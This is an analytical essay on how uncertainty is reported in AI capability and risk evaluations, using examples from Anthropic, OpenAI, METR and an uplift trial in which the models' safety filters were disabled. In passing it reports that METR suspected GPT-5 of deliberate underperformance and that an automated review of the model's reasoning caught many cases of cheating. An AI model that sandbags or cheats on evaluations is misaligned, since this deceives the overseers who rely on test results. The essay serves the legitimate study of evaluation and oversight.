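Readers can easily mistake a null result, where a study finds no clear effect, for proof that there is no effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result from the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

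Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered completion of three core tasks as their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

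Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The trial was too small because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

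Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though chance could explain the gap. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result happens to have the same upper limit.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. The estimate makes a very large average benefit from these models unlikely, but a benefit of 1.5 or 2 times, which might matter to someone worried about a rare catastrophe, is well within the interval.

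The result is also specific to the models and people in the trial. The models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and newer systems may make fewer such mistakes. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. More experienced users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case for frontier models. But better models will not necessarily close the gap. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who finished every task would have done only part of a real project.

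AI seems to help beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Even the bottom of the interval is a substantial benefit. A developer could give very different impressions by citing only the laboratory trial or only the computer tasks.

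A new laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether the answer has changed, but its results would probably be out of date by the time they were published. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

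## How should uncertainty be reported to people who must decide?

An interval like the biology trial's, from 0.24 to 2.62, will mean little to most hospital committees or ministers. Someone has to explain both the interval and the doubts that no interval covers in terms they can use. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food safety experts have done this for years, and their institutions have written rules for it.

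### Rules from climate science, intelligence and food safety

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) two scales for reporting uncertainty. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. The confidence scale runs through five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, not a probability. Authors usually choose one scale for each finding. They generally need high confidence before they give a probability, and if the evidence is too thin even for a confidence level, they describe the evidence and agreement instead, for example as "limited evidence, medium agreement". They may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't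 know. They must also explain how they reached each key finding. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them.

US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. It defines seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts can also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers might confuse the two. They should explain how the judgement differs from earlier reports and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter it.

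The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies more on numbers. Under its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), assessors analyse the uncertainty and decision-makers work out what to do about it, much as Jeffrey wanted. Assessors quantify the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can and describe the rest in words. They should always try to give a probability, even for a qualitative conclusion, because any well-defined conclusion answers a yes-or-no question.

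EFSA's figures for certainty often come from expert judgement rather than calculation. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an opinion on chickens, each expert rated their certainty about each conclusion as above 50%, 66–100% or 90–100%. The experts then explained their reasons to one another and agreed on a range.

The same word can mean different things in different systems. A 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report. The words are also imprecise for small risks. ICD 203 has no term for a probability below 1%, so analysts using its terms could not reassure a committee that accepts at most a 1% chance that a chatbot is unsafe. The IPCC's term for this range, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both one chance in 200 and one in a million.

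### One finding in three forms

Suppose the company improves its chatbot, and five evaluators test it in 400 conversations with simulated patients. They want to know whether it will name the warning symptoms in at least 90% of conversations with real patients. Four put the chance at about 75%. The fifth, a nurse who doubts that the simulated patients were realistic, puts it at 40%. All five would change their minds after a bad trial on one ward.

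| System | How the finding might read | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The chatbot will name the warning symptoms in at least 90% of conversations with patients (medium confidence). | The probability, and what would change the judgement |
| ICD 203 | The chatbot will probably name the warning symptoms in at least 90% of conversations with patients. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because all the patients were simulated. A bad ward trial would change it. | Anything more precise than 55–80% |
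| EFSA | The probability that the chatbot will name the warning symptoms in at least 90% of conversations with patients is 70–80%. This allows for the use of simulated patients but not for later updates to the chatbot. | A separate rating of the evidence, and what would change the judgement |

The IPCC version gives no probability because evaluators who have never tested the chatbot on a patient have little basis for high confidence. This is cautious, but a committee with a numerical limit would have to guess what "medium confidence" implies. The EFSA version is easier to use and to check later, though its range may make five people's judgement look more scientific than it is.

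None of these versions mentions the nurse's disagreement. IPCC authors could record it when they explain the finding, and ICD 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences. The EFSA evaluators could widen their range to 40–80%, but the committee might think all five were unsure, when four were fairly confident and one disagreed for a specific reason. It would be better to give both figures and the nurse's reason.

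### How readers respond to words and ranges

People differ considerably in how they understand words such as "likely". In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought IPCC statements conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. EFSA therefore tells its assessors to always give the numbers.

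Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number, another also saw a range, and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

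| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four online experiments, showing a range reduced people's trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. Chance could explain the drop for the range but not the drop for the verbal statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fourth experiment used migration statistics, a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they responded to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

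On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. Calling a number "estimated" without giving a range did not detectably change how certain people thought it was, either here or in the online experiment that tested the word.

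In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw the range, 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered both. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found that a range had a similarly small effect on trust in forecasts.

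Some people react badly to an estimate given as a range. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

These experiments support giving ranges, but they have limits. They compared precise numbers with vague words, so they don't show that a defined term such as "very likely" would reduce trust. They also measured trust, and a decision-maker can trust a number and still misuse it. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people did not perceive the number as noticeably more or less certain. A hospital committee might react the same way to a failure rate of 1–2% as to one of 0–20%, unless the report explains what the width means for the committee's decision.

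Most participants were also members of the public. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) calls for research with decision-makers, who may reach different conclusions depending on how experts present uncertainty. No published experiment of this kind seems to have used AI evaluation results.

### How strong is the knowledge behind a probability?

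Suppose two evaluators each estimate that a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations. One saw 50 failures in 1,000 conversations, and the other saw one failure in 20. Each then runs 20 more conversations and sees two failures. The first evaluator's estimate rises to 5.1%, and the second's rises to 7.5%. A hospital that accepts a failure rate of up to 7% could reasonably have acted on the first estimate and asked for more tests before acting on the second.

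A confidence interval would show this difference but not others. If a language model had played all 1,000 patients, the interval would be narrow even though the evaluators knew little about real patients. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* therefore recommends that assessors give a probability and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Even careful assessors may have to give a "weak" rating if they have little data. The paper also reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of their results had no estimate of variability. Many evaluators therefore need to add that estimate first.

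The amount of evidence behind a probability matters to most committees because they can wait, pay for another test or start with one ward, and those options are worth more when new evidence could easily change the estimate. The probability alone is enough if a committee must choose today between releasing a system and holding it back, and cares only about the expected loss. In that case, a 5% chance that the system is unsafe calls for the same choice however much evidence lies behind it.

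Confidence ratings are easy to misuse, however. In a critique written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that US agencies defined confidence levels inconsistently, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that senior readers struggled to understand the levels. In one nonsensical example from the critique, analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but that they have low confidence in this. If they know that little, they have no grounds for near certainty. Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by stating the specific weakness along with the rating, as in "moderate confidence, because we tested no real patients."

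### Doubts that resist numbers, and numbers that hide doubt

Delacroix and colleagues argue that doubts about interpretation should not be expressed as probabilities. Their examples include the physician's doubt over suspected abuse and a teacher's doubt about whether a student's reading of a novel reflects cultural bias or weak analysis. A figure of 60% would suggest that there is a fact to discover. Delacroix and colleagues also fear that professionals who rely on such figures will get worse at noticing what the figures leave out.

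This seems to conflict with EFSA's view that assessors should always try to give a probability, but the conflict is limited because EFSA also requires a question defined well enough that someone could, at least in principle, determine the true answer. We can define clearly enough whether a chatbot named the warning symptoms, but perhaps not whether it spoke respectfully. If not, the evaluators would do better to report who found it disrespectful and why.

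The economist Charles Manski warns against a different mistake, reporting a number with much more certainty than the evidence allows, which he calls "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which has given Congress single figures for a bill's effect on the budget over ten years, with no measure of uncertainty. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, so analysts should show what they can conclude from weak assumptions before they add stronger ones.

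Suppose evaluators run 200 conversations but cannot score 30 of them because the transcripts are too confused. The chatbot succeeds in 153 of the other 170, which is 90%. If it failed in all the unscored conversations, its success rate would be 153/200, or 76.5%. If it succeeded in all of them, the rate would be 183/200, or 91.5%. The evaluators can report 90% for the full set only if they assume that the unscored conversations were like the rest, which is doubtful if confused conversations are the ones that go wrong. A hospital that required 85% would need that assumption, but one that required 75% would not, because the chatbot would pass even if it had failed in every unscored conversation.

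### Templates for AI evaluations

Researchers have designed several templates to make reports on AI evaluations more complete. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. Under these criteria, developers should report measures of uncertainty, the number of test runs, how long their staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether the staff disagreed. They can leave out dangerous details if an independent third party sees them and vouches for them in the report.

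Under two of STREAM's criteria, a report should state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and give conditions that would falsify its conclusions. It should also disclose whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. These conclusions are about what the model can do and how risky it is, so a developer could meet both criteria without revealing whether a bad result would stop the release.

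*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but left out confidence intervals.

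OpenAI's report also shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. On an easy format of the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no more capable. On a harder format that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, but readers could not tell how much the choice mattered. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades show that developers had room to improve but do not show whether anyone has adopted the standard.

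In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. Their template covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and list changes that would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model. A committee can use this list to judge when to stop relying on an old result, but the list doesn't show which new result should reverse the committee's decision.

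Staufer and colleagues graded 20 existing reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations, 0.56 for assumptions and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These grades show the need for a template but don't measure its use.

Evaluation Cards are already in use as a public tool, partly because evaluators don't have to fill in forms. Reuel and colleagues fill the cards automatically from published sources, as they did for their audit of missing test details. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain summary. The summary replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One policy specialist they interviewed called the time saved "huge", but how well people can use the cards has not yet been tested systematically.

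The cards include warnings about whether others could repeat a test, how fully its makers documented it, who reported the score, and whether scores are comparable. These warnings do not measure how uncertain a score is. Evaluators can leave any field blank, and the field for a link to a plan registered before the test was empty for every benchmark.

### Stating what would change the decision

None of the three templates requires evaluators to state which finding would change the decision. ICD 203 comes closest, since it requires analysts to name indicators that would alter their judgements, but only where appropriate. Evaluators can't identify that finding alone, because they need to know how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

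Suppose a hospital will use a chatbot only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 10%, and the evaluators put that probability at 5%. They expect an unsafe chatbot to leave out the warning symptoms in 10% of conversations and a safe one to do so in 2%. The hospital plans a trial of 50 conversations on one ward. If the chatbot leaves out the symptoms in k of them, Bayes' theorem gives

new odds that it is unsafe = (0.05/0.95) × (0.10/0.02)ᵏ × (0.90/0.98)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

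The probability that the chatbot is unsafe falls to about 2% with two omissions but rises to about 11%, above the hospital's limit, with three. The evaluators could therefore add to their report: "Three omissions in the 50 trial conversations would put the risk above your limit."

That number depends on the assumed rates of 10% and 2%, so the evaluators should publish those rates and show how the number changes under other assumptions. The committee could then agree on the number before the trial begins, when nobody knows whether it will be convenient.

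## What happened to stated uncertainty in recent AI risk reports?

Developers of frontier models also set numerical thresholds in advance, and then have to judge from uncertain evidence whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has published enough about three of these judgements for outsiders to trace how it handled uncertainty from the evidence to the decision. In May 2025, uncertainty led the company to apply stricter safeguards. In February and August 2026, its public conclusions left out much of the uncertainty.

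### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic recalls that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for them. The safeguards include filters that check conversations in real time, vetting of users who ask for exemptions, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

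Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and another had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, give or take 13 points. That is about 2.5 times the first group's score, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. But 2.8 times 25% is 70%, which is well within the margin around 63%. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, give or take 11 points. Even the top of that range, 53%, is far below 70%, and Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

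The trial was only one of several tests, and every participant's plan had critical failures, but it shows how the rule works. Suppose two trials both find that a model multiplies scores by 2.5, one with a margin of 0.1 and the other with a margin of 0.5. A developer that adds safeguards only after proof of danger would add none in either case. A developer that adds them unless it can rule out danger would add them only after the second trial, where the true figure could be 3. Under this rule, a less precise result leads to more caution, so a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to run a better test. Requiring proof of danger would instead give it a reason to run a worse test.

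Precautionary filters will sometimes block a legitimate biologist, and a weak test can lead a company to apply them to a harmless model. But Anthropic still released Opus 4, so a false alarm would have done much less harm than holding the model back. A bigger problem is that Anthropic did not specify how unlikely the danger had to be for it to consider the risk acceptable, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it applies the same standard each time.

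### February 2026: a survey of 16 employees

The February report also covers the risk that AI could automate research, especially AI research, so quickly that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model as "very low".

Anthropic's own tests gave weaker support than that rating suggests. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems. On one internal set of research tasks, it did almost as well as the tasks could measure. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score under 0.6 would rule out parity with an entry-level researcher. A difference of 0.013 means little, especially as the test's designer chose the 0.6 threshold by judgement. Matching a junior researcher is also a long way from automating a whole company's research. Still, the test had not ruled out that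 parity. Anthropic had treated this kind of failure as a reason for caution when assessing weapons risks, but here it relied mainly on a staff survey.

The survey asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR saw the questions and found several faults, which it describes in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

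The most serious fault was the scale, on which the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. The unanimous answer is therefore compatible with a very low risk but does not establish one.

Five of the 16 initially chose something higher. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, although some of them might also have misunderstood the question. The follow-up could therefore correct errors only toward the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries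 of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer, and METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

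The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. They read in its title and opening line that their answers would help determine whether Opus 4.6 needed a higher safety level, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

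METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress might speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time it finished its review in late April, it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The later evidence is good reason to believe the conclusion, but it can't justify how confidently Anthropic stated it in February, before those months of public use.

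METR's suggested fixes would take little effort. Anthropic could offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people write any percentage. It could also use neutral wording and ask more people.

### August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

By its next report, Anthropic had replaced the comparison to junior researchers with a threshold for the speed of progress. The threshold has two conditions, as paraphrased in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

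Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered models that existed on 15 July. It described the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Anthropic called this "a potential early warning" of a much more extreme scenario, in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in computing power.

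*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version of an Anthropic report with a private version that Anthropic gave to METR. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

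The two descriptions can give readers very different impressions. If the central estimate was 1.97 and the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which might lower that chance to about 35%. Someone who read only the public sentence would be unlikely to guess that it had about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

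In the public version, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, Anthropic admitted that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers cannot tell from that statement how close the estimate was to the threshold.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because the threshold is an early warning, which models can cross before the risks become high.

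The wording of the threshold makes it hard to say whether "plausible" should have been enough. The cause of a speed-up only has to be plausible, so doubt about the cause favours caution, but Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself. On a strict reading, the threshold has not been crossed if Anthropic cannot rule out a doubling but does not observe or expect one. Under the rule it used for Opus 4, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed in that case.

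### METR's estimate in November

METR published a second document on 5 November, its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

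METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or in how the index converts test results into points. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so readers cannot dismiss the low figures as the result of poorly fitting assumptions.

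Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

The estimate also depended on models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen steady progress with one jump, at the model Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less likely.

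Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers), but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. It could therefore matter whether the threshold refers to the total speed-up or only to AI's share.

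In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted by emoji reaction that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the votes as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how such a large speedup could fit with overall progress only doubling. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times, and by more as researchers use up the easy ideas. Her calculation shows that the figures are compatible but doesn't confirm them.

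The table applies three possible rules to the Opus 4 trial and to METR's estimate.

| The developer acts if | Opus 4 trial: 63% ± 13 points, threshold at 70% | METR's estimate: 1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8, threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range is above the threshold | No | No |
| The best estimate is above the threshold | No | No |
| Any of the range is above the threshold | Yes | Yes |

The position is much the same in both columns. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 in line with the last rule, while its public statement in August 2026 is closer to the second. (METR's interval did not exist in August, but Anthropic's private estimate was at least as close to 2.)

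Some news coverage also left out the uncertainty. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) includes the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 and the limits on METR's access in one short paragraph.

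### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the redacted information.

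Readers can examine the index scores behind the figure of 1.9, so they can partly check whether progress has doubled. They cannot check why. Cotra notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that it removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The threshold depends on both the doubling and its cause. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

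Publishing everything would not have resolved the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. But it would have let other experts try.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This argument is respectable on safety as well as commercial grounds, since if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing ways to speed it up would make that worse.

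The argument is much less convincing for the sentence missing from the August report. A competitor who read that Anthropic might have exceeded a factor of 2 would not learn how to do the same, and would already know from the public version that the speed-up was significant. The sentence would be more useful to governments than to competitors. Mowshowitz, who was glad that Anthropic allowed the investigation, suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment.

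### Meeting the threshold on expectation

In the first week of November, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than "on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Acting on an expected doubling can be better than waiting to observe one, because it gives a company time to prepare. Relying on an expectation also meant that Anthropic did not have to say whether its August statement had been wrong.

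But the policy already covered expectations in August. A company whose speed-up is just below 2, and whose models help build their successors, might well expect to pass 2 before long. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it has to look and how sure it has to be. If Anthropic had published a probability of passing 2 within the next six months, readers could have seen its expectation change between August and November.

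### How OpenAI reported a similar doubt

OpenAI was more open about a similar doubt that same August. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and did so before it had resolved the doubt. However, the Hugging Face break-in had put OpenAI under more pressure to speak.

An earlier OpenAI case shows a different way of dealing with doubt. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose or that the results might mislead for some other reason. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two responses. An automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident in the results. Asking the developer is sensible because it knows things about its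 model that no test will reveal. But this approach relies on trusting the developer's answers, and a confidence interval cannot show how much a conclusion depends on that trust.

### Why doubt disappeared from the conclusions

Reporting only whether an estimate passes a threshold loses information. When Anthropic had to say whether progress had doubled, 1.97 and 1.2 both became "not yet". In the survey, 1% and 49% both became "unlikely". A related problem is that, as Mowshowitz points out, the risk ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, unlike the bands that climate scientists and intelligence analysts use.

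This explains why information disappeared, but not why the result was reassuring. An estimate close to a threshold can be rounded either way, and Anthropic rounded toward caution with Opus 4. A second explanation is that the people who write these reports have an interest in the answer. Anthropic had planned to complete several expensive security and monitoring measures by the time its models reached the threshold for automated research, so concluding that they had not yet reached it gave the company more time. Mowshowitz thought in August that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of the measures.

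The February faults fit this explanation quite well. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, followed up only the alarming answers, and left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's tools, which made the result sound slightly stronger. All three made the risk look lower. But this evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the faults come from one survey and a reviewer checking a claim of low risk will mostly look for faults that weaken it.

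Other decisions fit the second explanation badly. Anthropic took on the burden of ASL-3 without proof that Opus 4 needed it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also gave METR the private text that exposed the gap between the two versions, and let METR publish the comparison. Anthropic's interests may also conflict. A company selling shares might want investors to believe that its research is accelerating, but it also has legal reasons to warn them about risks.

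Anthropic can fairly argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was its best guess, that it had admitted to being less confident, and that METR agreed about the level of catastrophic risk. Its private estimate was close to the one METR reached three months later, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The estimators do not seem to have been fooling themselves. The doubt disappeared between the private version and the public one. Both explanations could apply there, since someone had to reduce an estimate to a short statement and the company benefited from the one it chose.

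If the threshold alone caused the problem, Anthropic could fix it by publishing its estimate, its range and the probability that it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's own interests also contributed, those numbers would tend to be too low, and an outsider with access to the private evidence would have to check them. METR did this for the August report, but its review appeared about twelve weeks later. If Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old pace, they would have improved as much in those twelve weeks as they used to in about five months.

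## Has public input into evaluation changed what AI companies release?

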